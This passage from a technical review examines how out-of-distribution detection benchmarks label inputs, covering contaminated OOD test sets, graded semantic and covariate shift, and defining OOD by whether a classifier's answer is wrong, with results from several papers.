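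Yang and colleagues interpret the class names more broadly. They widen each ID class as far as they can without merging it with another, so cases like the cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles don't count as OOD. In WordNet, the narrowest category that includes both cats and dogs is "carnivore", so the same procedure would turn the cat-or-dog classifier into one of felines and canines, and the wolf would no longer count as OOD. They also discard every class of organism, because WordNet mixes scientific and everyday categories of living things.

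As a result, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes, contains no animal classes. The dataset that Bitterwolf and colleagues built for the same 1,000 ID classes takes 35 of its 64 OOD classes from a collection of wildlife photographs. Two careful teams applied the new-class rule to the same classifier task but tested detectors on almost entirely different kinds of objects.

A class can also be missing from a classifier's outputs but familiar from earlier training. Many ImageNet classifiers start from a network trained on a larger collection. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which describes a dataset of industrial objects, warns that such networks may have seen images similar to the OOD test images, which would make detection look easier than it is. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a larger advantage on OOD classes that also occur in ImageNet-21K,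 and found no substantial difference. The new-class rule ignores pretraining, since a network that once learned "fur seal" still cannot give that answer if "fur seal" is not among its final classes.

### Images with several objects

Even when class names are clear, an image may show more than one thing. If "T-shirt" is an ID class and a test image is labelled "athlete", the athlete is probably wearing a T-shirt. Bitterwolf and colleagues call an image OOD only if no object from any ID class is visible, even in the background. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, treats objects other than the main one as a kind of semantic OOD content. A small T-shirt at the edge of a picture could make the picture ID under the first rule and OOD under the second.

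Bitterwolf and colleagues adopted the stricter rule because it is already an assumption of standard evaluations, which count every accepted image from the OOD set as a mistake. To check this assumption, the three researchers inspected 400 random images from each of eleven OOD test sets for ImageNet classifiers. They left out images they could not decide on, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

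| OOD test set | What it contains | Share of images with ID content |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes from 50 kinds of environment | 59.5% |
| Species | Wildlife, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | Other ImageNet classes, chosen by distance in WordNet | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | Other ImageNet classes, chosen by distance in WordNet | 41.6% |
| COOD | Other ImageNet classes | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | Other ImageNet classes | 32.1% |
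| 360OpenSet | Classes from an older version of ImageNet | 26.9% |
| Textures | Surface patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Other ImageNet images that a classifier confidently misjudged | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Images that human labellers judged to be OOD | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the shares could be off by about 5 points, which hardly matters for the worst cases. Some of the contamination comes from classes that overlap with ImageNet's. Places includes "hayfield", although "hay" is an ImageNet class, and the largest group in Species is fungi, most of which fall under "mushroom". The rest comes from objects that happen to be in the picture, such as a plane in the sky or a plate beside a table knife. Filtering by class name can remove the hayfields, but someone has to look at the pictures to find the incidental objects.

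The replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), has 5,879 images. For each candidate class, the authors consulted WordNet's definitions, species taxonomy and Wikipedia to check whether it overlapped with an ID class. They then looked at every image and removed it if an ID object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the OOD object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the screen also showed the five ID classes that a classifier ranked as most likely. This was sensible, but it may have made them more likely to miss objects that the classifier had also missed.

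### What contamination does to the score

Suppose that a share c of a supposed OOD set shows ID content, and that the detector treats those images exactly like ordinary ID images. Let A be its AUROC on the genuinely OOD images. Now compare a random image from the OOD set with a random ID image. With probability 1 − c, the image from the OOD set is genuine and gets the higher score with probability A. With probability c, it shows ID content, and the comparison is a coin toss. Therefore

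measured AUROC = (1 − c)A + 0.5c.

If A = 0.95 and c = 0.5, the measured AUROC is 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.725, so an excellent detector looks mediocre. On Places, where c is 0.595, even a perfect detector would score only 0.70. Contamination also makes detectors look more alike. With c = 0.5, a second detector with A = 0.85 would score 0.675, so a true difference of 0.10 shrinks to 0.05.

The coin toss is an assumption. A detector may find an image with ID content unusual, since a plate at the edge of a photograph does not look like a typical ImageNet plate. If B is the AUROC on the images with ID content, the general formula is (1 − c)A + cB. Better recognition can then lower the measured score. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a picture of a flying fox, which is not an ID class, with oranges in the background, which are. A strong classifier recognises the oranges with enough confidence that the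 detector accepts the image as ID, and the evaluation counts this as a mistake. A weaker classifier predicts "squirrel monkey", but with so little confidence that the detector flags the image as OOD, and the evaluation counts this as correct.

In a hypothetical example with c = 0.5, a strong detector with A = 0.95 and B = 0.5 scores 0.725, while a weaker one with A = 0.85 and B = 0.7 scores 0.775. The weaker detector scores higher because it rejects ID objects that it fails to recognise.

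The measurements in *In or Out?* allow a rough check of the coin-toss assumption. They use FPR@95, here the share of OOD images that a detector accepts as ID when it accepts 95% of ID images. For one strong classifier with a detector called ViM, which combines features and outputs, cleaning reduced this share from 49.9% to 26.1% on Places and from 53.8% to 22.1% on Species. If ViM had accepted the images with ID content as often as ordinary ID images, the figures before cleaning would have been about 67% and 64%. The measured figures imply that it accepted roughly two-thirds of the ID-content images in Places and nearly four-fifths of those in Species, compared with 95% of ordinary ID images.

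Cleaning also widened the gap between two detectors that had looked nearly equal. With a similar classifier on Places, 59.5% of images passed a detector based on confidence and 58.3% passed one based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. After cleaning, 39.9% passed the confidence detector and 32.0% passed the Mahalanobis detector.

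The coin-toss assumption fails badly on Places, where all six detectors compared in *ClusterMine* (2025) have an AUROC above 0.90. With about 60% contamination, a detector that treated ID content as ID could not exceed 0.70. The best of the six, which compares an image with the names of the ID classes, reached 0.923. Even if it ranked every genuine OOD image correctly, it must have scored Places images with ID content as more OOD than ordinary ID images at least 87% of the time. The same detector came last on a hand-cleaned successor to NINCO, with 0.925. *ClusterMine* therefore uses Places as an example of a bad benchmark, because detectors do well on it by rejecting images that are more likely to be ID. Perhaps they respond to the type of photograph, since a wide view of a hayfield differs from a typical ImageNet picture of hay.

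The problem also affects models that locate objects in images. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found ID objects, such as dining tables, in the OOD sets for these models. Some had no annotation, so searching the labels would not have revealed them. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes contamination that occurs when a benchmark declares one class OOD but leaves that class's training examples in the normal data used to fit the OOD detector. The detector then learns to accept the class it should flag, which can reverse its scores.

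### Labels from human agreement

The cleaned datasets depend on people's judgements of images, and people disagree. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They started from ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 images that nearly every ImageNet benchmark treats as ID. An earlier relabelling project had failed to assign 2,597 of these images to any of the 1,000 classes.

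Two trained annotators independently examined each of the 2,597 images. For each image, they had a description written by a language model, reverse image search results, the original label, and examples of the ID classes most easily confused with it. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image received a label only if all three agreed. To label an image OOD, they also had to name what it showed. They labelled 655 images OOD and 962 ID, and left 980 as ambiguous.

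The earlier project had marked 474 of the images as definitely showing no ImageNet class. The new annotators confirmed this for 205 but found a valid ImageNet object in 197. About four in ten of these firm human labels were therefore wrong, or at least disputable.

Requiring agreement makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it leaves the hardest cases unlabelled. Here, 38% of the images were dropped from the test for this reason, though a deployed detector would still receive images like them. The 655 OOD images are also an unusual selection, because the people who built ImageNet had originally labelled each one as an ID class. The best of 21 detectors on a strong classifier let through 65.0% of them, compared with 16.9% of NINCO images. These results show how detectors perform on images that are easily mistaken for ID, but they are little help in estimating how often detectors will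 fail on a particular user's inputs.

People and models can find different inputs hard. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a detector on a strong classifier accepted 98% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier tended to mistake for sea lions. Most people would also struggle to tell these animals apart, but a classifier of the same type with "fur seal" among its classes named the animal correctly in 92% of the pictures. The first detector also accepted 84% of doughnuts, which the classifier confused with bagels, a mistake few people would make. One popular network with the ViM detector accepted every plain black, white or grey image, which a broken or covered camera might produce.

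Rozumnyi and colleagues provide similar evidence. They gave models trained on images and captions a list of names for things outside the ID classes, so that a detector could flag any image that matched one of those names better than an ID name. With the best list that a language model could generate in advance, at least 51% of the 655 images went unflagged. With the correct names of the objects, the best model left only 6% unflagged, so it could separate images that had misled human annotators once it had the right names. Human agreement therefore helps establish what an image shows, but it is a poor guide to how difficult the image will be for a detector.

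### A border without a sharp line

Long and colleagues doubt that better annotation can settle which inputs are OOD. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, yet after enough removals no heap is left. Similarly, one could line up animals from an ordinary dog through wolf-like breeds to a wolf and then a fox, with no step large enough to mark where OOD begins. They conclude that researchers should measure how far an input has shifted and stop arguing about whether it is OOD.

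The argument fits subspecies and gradual changes well, but it fits some of the other examples less well. Whether to call an animal an "African bush elephant" or an "African elephant" is a question about names, which a reference book can settle, and the example of the athlete's T-shirt is about which objects count. An aeroplane is clearly not a dog, just as an empty floor is clearly not a heap, even though "dog" and "heap" have vague borders.

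Benchmarks already graded OOD inputs crudely. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the usual division into near-OOD sets, whose new classes are similar to the known ones, and far-OOD sets, whose content is very different. Long and colleagues replace these two groups with a grid. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, grades ImageNet-21K images relative to ImageNet-1K as follows.

1. CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar features, turns each image into a list of numbers.
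2. A rotation of these numbers separates them into a semantic half and a covariate half. To find the rotation, the researchers used only text, because it is easy to change one part of a phrase at a time. Training brings the semantic halves of "a photo of a dog" and "a sketch of a dog" closer together than those of "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a car". For the covariate half, it does the reverse.
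3. They apply the same rotation to images, relying on CLIP's matching of images and text.
4. For each test image, they measure the distance from its semantic half to the semantic halves of the ID images and take the nearest one. In practice, they use the tenth nearest, to reduce noise. They do the same with the covariate half.
5. They divide each distance into eight levels, which gives 64 groups of images.

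They evaluated eight detectors on the same classifier, treating one group at a time as the OOD set and computing the AUROC against ordinary ImageNet test images. They then repeated the test with generated images in 51 styles, including watercolour, pixel art and papercut, because ImageNet-21K contains few extreme styles. The table shows the average change in AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) with each additional level for five of the detectors.

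| Detector | Semantic shift, ImageNet-21K | Covariate shift, ImageNet-21K | Covariate shift, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | +5.6 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | +6.6 | −2.2 | +1.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| RankFeat | +0.8 | +0.8 | −1.0 |

Most detectors scored nearly 40 points higher on the largest semantic shift than on the smallest. The scores of GradNorm, which tends to flag images with evenly spread class probabilities, and RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of the features before scoring, barely changed. Long and colleagues suggest that these two may rely on low-level details that CLIP doesn't capture.

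The main objection is that the grades come from another model's features. Long and colleagues reply that CLIP was trained on so much data that it can act as a "referee". They also tested the semantic and covariate halves of its features separately. CLIP classified 67.5% of ImageNet images correctly using only the semantic half, compared with 70.1% using all its features. Using only the covariate half, it classified 7.3% correctly. The separation is good but incomplete, since the covariate half still does better than the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

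Taking the grades from a separate model avoids the most direct circularity, where a detector helps define its own labels. But it may still favour detectors that resemble the measuring method. The detector with the steepest gain, 6.6 points per level, also measures distance to the nearest ID images, though in a different network's features. The results cannot show whether GradNorm and RankFeat are insensitive to meaning or CLIP measures it inaccurately.

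The two kinds of shift are also hard to separate in real images. Of the 43,793 ImageNet-21K images with the greatest covariate shift, 88% also have the greatest semantic shift, and none have the smallest. The researchers had to leave out groups with too few images. The generated set avoids this problem by having 5,000 images in every group, but detectors can partly recognise that the images are generated.

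Grading also keeps the binary in/out label. The benchmark computes each AUROC by treating every image in a group as OOD, even in the group with the smallest semantic shift, where some images may deserve an ID label. A score near 0.5 on that group could mean that the detector is failing, or that it is correctly treating African bush elephants as African elephants. The grid is more informative than a single score because it shows where a detector starts to respond, but the user still has to decide where it should start.

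### Which changes should count

The grid measures two kinds of change, and benchmark designers have to specify which of them a detector should flag. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the standard definition, under which data is OOD whenever its distribution differs from the training distribution. They worry that people will announce progress on "OOD data" when the progress applies to only one kind of difference. They distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and offer a template for stating which kinds a paper covers. Going by the ordinary meaning of the words, the blurred cat belongs to a transformed distribution and the aeroplane to the complement, which is everything that is neither cat nor dog.

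Such a template would be useful because even the existing terms are used inconsistently. Yang and colleagues use "semantic shift" to mean that the class is new, but *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) lists "semantic shifts" among the transformations that leave the class the same.

Yang and colleagues tested whether detectors respond more to new classes or to changes in how familiar classes are depicted. They used ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of new classes in the usual ImageNet style, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions of familiar classes. They measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a network trained on a separate collection of photographs, and divided each dataset into 100 groups by distance. At the same distance, three newer detectors, including ViM, separated the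 renditions from ordinary ImageNet images better than they separated the new classes.

In a more direct test, they labelled the renditions ID and the new classes OOD, as the new-class rule requires. Averaged over 13 networks, all nine detectors had an AUROC below 0.5. Confidence came closest to chance, with 0.48, while ViM had 0.36. ViM usually gives a painting of a familiar object a higher OOD score than a photograph of an unfamiliar one.

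Even a small change to an image can raise its OOD score. The classifier recognised an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and ViM rated the photograph as more ID than over 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the classifier was still 98% confident, but ViM rated the image as more ID than only 62% of ImageNet-OOD. The researchers also ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights, which have no training distribution to compare an image with. The detectors still gave blurred images higher OOD scores than ordinary ones, but they separated images of new classes from ordinary ones no better than chance.

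These results seem to contradict Long and colleagues, who found that semantic shift had a much larger effect than covariate shift, which slightly hindered detection. Differences in design explain most of the disagreement. ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K come from the same collection process, so even the highest covariate level on that grid contains few images as unusual as the paintings in ImageNet-R. When Long and colleagues used generated images with stronger styles, covariate shift increased the AUROC of five of the eight detectors. On those images, one level of covariate shift had a slightly larger effect on Mahalanobis distance than one level of semantic shift.

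The comparisons also differ. Long and colleagues count every graded image as OOD and ask whether an unusual style makes it easier to detect. A moderate change of style may make the object harder to recognise and weaken the evidence that it is new. Yang and colleagues compare images that have only a new style with images that have only a new class. A level of semantic shift and a level of covariate shift on the IS-OOD grid are not equal amounts of change, so the larger gain per semantic level does not prove that detectors are more sensitive to meaning. Yang and colleagues put both kinds of change on one scale, but that scale also comes from a network's features. If those features understate differences of style, the paintings had really shifted more than the new classes they were matched with. The direct test, which does not depend on this scale, leaves little doubt that a strong change of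 style can outweigh a new class.

For text, the answer depends on the detector. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides a text's features into semantic features, which help predict its class, and background features, which do not. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. Replacing film reviews with book reviews shifts the background features. The semantic features shift when a flight-booking system receives a request for a meal voucher.

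"Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them" compares two detectors on 14 pairs of datasets. One uses a classifier's confidence, and the other uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model trained on the in-distribution texts predicts the words of a new one. Confidence did better on the two pairs with new classes, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.60 for news topics and 0.89 against 0.75 for encyclopedia entries. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs with a background shift.

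If background features are independent of both the class and the semantic features, they multiply the probability of every class by the same factor, which cancels when the classifier computes p(y|x). An ideal classifier's confidence therefore does not depend on them. Perplexity depends on every word, so a change of subject raises it even if the words that express praise or blame stay the same. Only two pairs tested semantic shift, so the evidence for that half of the result is thin, but it agrees with the theory and with a simulation in the same paper.

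Detecting a background shift is not always useful, because the shift may not make the model less accurate. When a classifier trained on film reviews was tested on reviews of businesses, perplexity separated the two kinds of review with an AUROC of 0.99. Yet the classifier was right about 94.4% of the business reviews and 93.8% of the film reviews, so flagging the business reviews would have done little to identify its errors. For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, perplexity also detected a change of source well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but the model's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%. Both cases are background shifts, and the new-class rule would label nearly all of these texts ID, even though the model became much less reliable in the second case.

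## Labelling by whether the model gets the input wrong

The new-class rule does not depend on how well a model performs on an input. If the goal of flagging inputs is to prevent mistakes, one can instead label each input by whether the model gets it wrong.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose this for runtime monitors, which are components that watch a model in use and reject unsafe predictions. Let f(x) be the model's answer to input x, and let Ω(x) be the correct answer. The model scope is the set of all inputs that the model gets right:

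D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

A perfect monitor accepts everything inside the scope and rejects everything outside it. Out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection is the task of imitating that monitor.

For the cat-or-dog classifier, the aeroplane and the wolf are outside the scope because neither available answer is correct. Labelling the drawing and the blurred cat requires running the classifier. If it calls both "dog", it is right about the drawing, which is therefore ID, and wrong about the blurred cat, which is OOD. With the detector scores used earlier, the OOD image has the higher score in seven of nine pairs, an AUROC of 0.78. The same scores gave 0.5 when only new categories counted as OOD and 0.875 when any unusual appearance did.

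Guérin and colleagues treat the usual in/out label as a proxy for model error. They think it relies on the assumption that a network classifies inputs correctly if they resemble its training data and incorrectly if they don't. This assumption fails when a model correctly classifies an input from another source, because rejecting that input makes the system less available without preventing an error. It also fails when a model misclassifies an in-distribution input, because a detector that accepts the input lets the error through.

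### Brightness and accuracy cutoffs

Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps and recorded the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-34, to show how hard it is to say where OOD begins. They suggest that one could call a set of images OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user chooses. They do not fix the threshold, so the two cutoffs in the table are only illustrations.

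| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Label of the set with a cutoff of 0.75 | Label of the set with a cutoff of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original images) | 0.937 | ID | ID |
| 2 | 0.804 | ID | OOD |
| 3 | 0.552 | OOD | OOD |
| 4 | 0.379 | OOD | OOD |

The network classifies 80.4% of the images at factor 2 correctly, so raising the cutoff from 0.75 to 0.85 changes the label of every image in that set from ID to OOD, including those it classifies correctly. The set's label is also a poor guide to whether the network gets a single image right. Guérin and colleagues show a cat that the network recognises at all four brightness levels and a frog that it misclassifies at the original brightness. Under either cutoff, the brightest version of the cat is labelled OOD and the unaltered frog is labelled ID.

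An image's label also depends on which other images are in its set. A set with equal numbers of images at factors 1 and 2 has an accuracy of 0.87, so the factor 2 images are ID even with a cutoff of 0.85. A set with equal numbers at factors 1 and 3 has an accuracy of 0.74, which makes even the original photographs OOD. In a set of one image, accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so any cutoff between them gives the same label as the model scope. Guérin and colleagues think the set-level rule is useful for noticing when a deployed model's performance is dropping over time, which is a different problem from deciding whether to trust one prediction.

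### Ordinary inputs that the model misclassifies

Two other proposals, like that of Guérin and colleagues, label an input by whether the model gets it wrong. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, give an input the label z = +1 if the model's prediction f(x) equals the correct class y, and z = −1 otherwise. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, want a detector to reject an input whenever the model's prediction differs from what a person would expect. In practice, they use human annotators' class labels for the images as the expected predictions.

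| Labelling rule | Ordinary image, wrong answer | Known class in a new style, right answer | Known class in a new style, wrong answer | New class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only new classes count as OOD | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| New classes and new styles count as OOD | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Model errors count as OOD | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Averly and Chao point out that the rules in the first two rows are special cases of the error rule. The error rule reduces to accepting every known class in every style if the classifier never misclassifies those images, and to rejecting every new style if the classifier is always right on ordinary images and always wrong on restyled ones. Real classifiers fall between these two cases.

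The three proposals all reject misclassified ID inputs, but they handle them differently. Guérin and colleagues put them in one class with all other errors. Averly and Chao keep them as a separate category, so a detector gets separate results for ordinary mistakes, restyled images and new classes. Zhu and colleagues redefine "in-distribution" to refer to the distribution of training images the model classifies correctly, so a misclassified training image is not in-distribution. They also set the detector's threshold using only correctly classified training images.

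A similar change can improve a detector. Guérin and colleagues tested a monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of training images and rejects inputs that fall outside them. The ResNet-34 they used misclassifies 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving out misclassified training images when drawing the boxes raised the average share of model errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77. The share of rejections that were justified stayed at about 0.68.

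In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) separate distributional shift, a difference between the sources of training and test data, from functional uncertainty, which concerns where a particular model can be trusted. Even with no shift, a model may do badly on rare inputs that its finite training set hardly covered. But they don't label single inputs as in or out of distribution, and they judge an error by its effect on the whole robot. For example, a delivery drone is less likely to collide with something if it fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed than if it misses a nearby tree.

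Under the error rule, the bird and the tree are both out of scope. A system-level rule could allow the missed bird, as well as an ordinary image that the drone's classifier gets wrong if nothing depends on the answer. Such a rule is closer to what an operator cares about, but it makes labels harder to produce. Sinha and colleagues note that the consequences of an error can depend on the state of the system, so the same photograph might need different labels at different flying speeds.

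### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested whether methods that do well at ordinary OOD detection also do well at catching errors. They paired each of three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine OOD sets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the ID test images, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network fail. With two network architectures, this gave 54 test scenarios.

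They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by copying the known ID and OOD labels. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, its median recall, the share of model errors it caught, was below 0.93, and all the errors it missed were on ID images. Every rejection in these scenarios was justified, since no answer can be correct for a new class. For altered and adversarial images, the detector missed more errors and rejected many correct answers.

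The 7% figure depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a test has n ID images, which the model classifies with accuracy a, and m images of new classes. The model makes (1 − a)n errors on the ID images and m on the others. A perfect OOD detector catches only the latter, so

share of errors caught = m / (m + (1 − a)n).

If a = 0.937 and there are as many new-class images as ID images, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the model's errors. It catches 61% with one new-class image for every ten ID images, and 14% with one for every hundred. The detector helps less when new classes are rarer because a larger share of the errors are on ID images.

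The brightness figures give a similar estimate for altered images. In a test with equal numbers of original images and images at brightness factor 3, a perfect OOD detector would catch 88% of the model's errors. But the model would have been right on 55% of the images the detector rejected.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. Two of them, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, use features. The other four use either confidence or energy, a score computed from all of the network's raw class outputs. Each of these two scores was tested with and without ReAct, which clips unusually large values inside the network. For every pair of monitors, they ran a statistical test to check whether one was consistently better across the 54 scenarios.

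Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall when the task was to catch errors, but not when it was to catch OOD images. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see with error labels. Guérin and colleagues conclude that OOD tests are not a reliable way to choose a monitor for catching errors. They gave each monitor the threshold that worked best on the test, except Outside-the-Box, which has no threshold. An operator without labelled failures could not choose thresholds this way, so the comparison might look different in use.

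### The same pictures under different classifiers

Averly and Chao ran a larger comparison with ImageNet as the ID data, using eight datasets of new classes, four datasets of known classes with covariate shift, six main classifiers and five detectors. The covariate-shift datasets show how much error labels depend on the classifier. ImageNetV2 contains photographs collected about ten years after ImageNet in much the same way, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a classifier got wrong with high confidence. The table gives the share of each dataset that the error rule labels OOD, calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

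| Dataset | ResNet-50 | CLIP with a ResNet-50 | CLIP with a larger network (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 27.6% | 40.5% | 24.2% |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 75.9% | 64.5% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) | 63.8% | 39.4% | 12.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 100% | 77.2% | 29.3% |

Nearly two-thirds of ImageNet-R is OOD for an ordinary ResNet-50, but only about one-eighth is OOD for the largest CLIP model. Whether a drawing of a familiar object is OOD is disputed, and under this definition the answer depends on the classifier.

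If all of ImageNet-R is labelled OOD, a better classifier can make a detector look worse. Averly and Chao set a confidence detector to accept 95% of ID images. It then accepted 71.6% of ImageNet-R images with ResNet-50 and 92.3% with a CLIP model of similar size, which is much worse detection under the fixed label. But the CLIP model also classified 60.6% of the ImageNet-R images correctly, compared with 36.2% for ResNet-50, so a good part of the extra acceptance was justified.

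No detector was best at everything. Confidence was best at catching misclassified ID images for all six main classifiers. With ResNet-50 and a threshold that accepted 95% of correctly classified ID images, confidence still accepted 61.7% of the misclassified ones, compared with 78.7% for ViM and 89.6% for GradNorm. But on Textures, a dataset of surface patterns that the test treated as new classes, ViM accepted only 9.1% of images and confidence accepted 45.1%. Errors were generally easier to detect with more accurate classifiers, but often harder when GradNorm was the detector.

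When Averly and Chao set the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images, instead of the usual 95% of all ID images, all five detectors also caught more images of new classes. Misclassified images tend to have low confidence, so excluding them allows a stricter threshold.

Confidence gained the most from this change, which brought it level with the newer detectors. Zhu and colleagues report a larger effect, which put confidence ahead of GradNorm. With a ResNet-50 and four OOD datasets, confidence's FPR@95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all ID images counted, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did. Across 45 classifiers and eight test datasets, they found that no detector consistently beat confidence by a large margin, and they suggest that researchers may have overestimated recent progress. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that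 training a classifier raises the probability of the correct class, which makes confidence well suited to predicting errors.

### Lucky answers and shortcuts

A correct answer does not always mean that the model can handle the input. If a classifier answers "dog" to everything, every photograph of a dog counts as ID, however blurred. Similarly, if 100 pictures of cats and dogs are so badly corrupted that the classifier can only guess, about 50 will be labelled ID and 50 OOD. No detector could separate the two groups, because they differ only in whether the guess happened to be right.

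Shortcuts are harder to notice because they repeatedly give the right answer. Sinha and colleagues describe a household robot that identifies cooking items by the kitchen behind them. The robot never learned what a pan looks like, but a pan on the hob still counts as in scope because the robot identifies it correctly. The same pan counts as out of scope on a sofa, where the robot gets it wrong.

This matters little to a monitor deciding about one prediction, since accepting a correct answer does no immediate harm, but it does matter to anyone who takes the label as evidence that the model will handle similar inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines model scope by the features the network detects in the input. The network locates the corners of a runway in a photograph taken from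 an approaching aircraft. An input is in scope if the network's internal features include the task-relevant ones on which its output has been shown to rely. An input that the network answers correctly without those features would be out of scope.

The network's features were broken into 512 recurring components. The training images came from four sources with different visual styles, including a flight simulator and satellite photographs. Components that were active about equally often in all four sources, such as one for runway edges, counted as content, while those active mainly in some of the sources counted as style. The output layer placed about 82% of its weight on content components.

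A detector that checked for 34 of the components separated images with a runway from images without one with an AUROC of 0.96. This is a good result, but it doesn't test the definition's main advantage. The in/out labels came from how the researchers had cropped the photographs, and none of the OOD images contained a runway. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the detector would catch a correct answer based on a shortcut when a runway is present. About 22% of the components the detector used were also style components.

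### Labels that change with retraining

If a retrained cat-or-dog classifier recognises the blurred cat but misreads the drawing, the two images swap labels. Guérin and colleagues accept this, since a different network makes different errors and needs a different monitor. But a benchmark then can't have one permanent list of in/out labels, and a fair comparison of detectors has to use the same classifier throughout. Averly and Chao left ReAct out of their comparison because it can change the classifier's accuracy, and therefore the labels they would have scored it against.

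Retraining is also a normal part of running these systems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes OOD detection as a possible trigger for retraining both the model and its detector and for revising the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. With error labels, the operator would also have to relabel the test data, but this only requires running the new model on it.

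Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, proposes a definition that depends less on any single model. He considers a runway photograph with an eagle in one corner, when no training image contained an eagle. The photograph could not have come from the training distribution, yet one would expect the model to handle it. Valentin concludes that "out-of-distribution" is often a misnomer. He imagines retraining the model many times with different random seeds, samples of the data or architectures, and calls an input in-distribution if it meets three conditions:

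1. A correct answer exists.
2. The retrained models' uncertainty estimates are very likely to be reliable.
3. The retrained models make similar predictions.

Under this rule, an input is ID if the model's uncertainty estimate still holds, even if its answer is wrong. Suppose the classifier gives the blurred cat a 55% probability of being a dog, and its retrained versions give similar figures. If about 55% of comparably blurred animals are dogs, the estimate is sound and the image is ID, whereas the error rule labels it OOD because "dog" is wrong. The wolf is OOD under both rules because none of the classifier's possible answers is correct.

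Requiring retrained models to agree removes many lucky answers, but they can still agree on a wrong answer. Valentin gives the example of linear models trained on the same data, which may continue to agree far outside the range of that data, where they are all wrong. Retrained networks could also learn the same shortcut.

The uncertainty estimate is also difficult to check, because a single outcome can't show whether "55% dog" was a good estimate. Testing it requires a group of similar inputs. Valentin's simulations suggest that a test with a 10% margin of error needs about 10,000 samples to keep the chance of wrongly failing a well-calibrated model below 1%. Someone must also decide which inputs are similar enough to group together, as with the brightened images.

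### Correct answers for the test inputs

Guérin and colleagues argue that error labels are easy to compute, because researchers can run the model on datasets with known class labels. This is true for ordinary test images, but the class label of a heavily altered image may itself be in doubt. They ask whether one of their brightest images is "still a dog", and the error rule can't label that image until someone decides whether it is.

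For images from new classes, researchers usually don't check whether the classifier is wrong. Averly and Chao, like Zhu and colleagues, mark every image in Places and Textures as an error, reasoning that the classifier has no correct answer available. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many of these images show ImageNet objects, so some of the error labels can be wrong. If a classifier answers "zebra" for a photograph of a zebra filed under "striped", for example, the test counts a correct answer as a mistake.

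Other tasks require a decision about what counts as an error. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a model that draws a box around a runway. They counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 0.7 of the area the two boxes cover together. The usual threshold of 0.5 could put more images in scope without any change to the model. Numerical predictions likewise need a limit on the acceptable error.

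In deployment, nobody knows the correct answer when the input arrives. Dario and colleagues call the model scope "purely theoretical" because mapping it fully would require the correct answer and the model's prediction for every possible input. A monitor can still be tested on a labelled sample, but the test shows how well it predicts errors on similar inputs. An operator still has to judge whether future inputs will resemble the sample.

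### Hard cases and unfamiliar inputs

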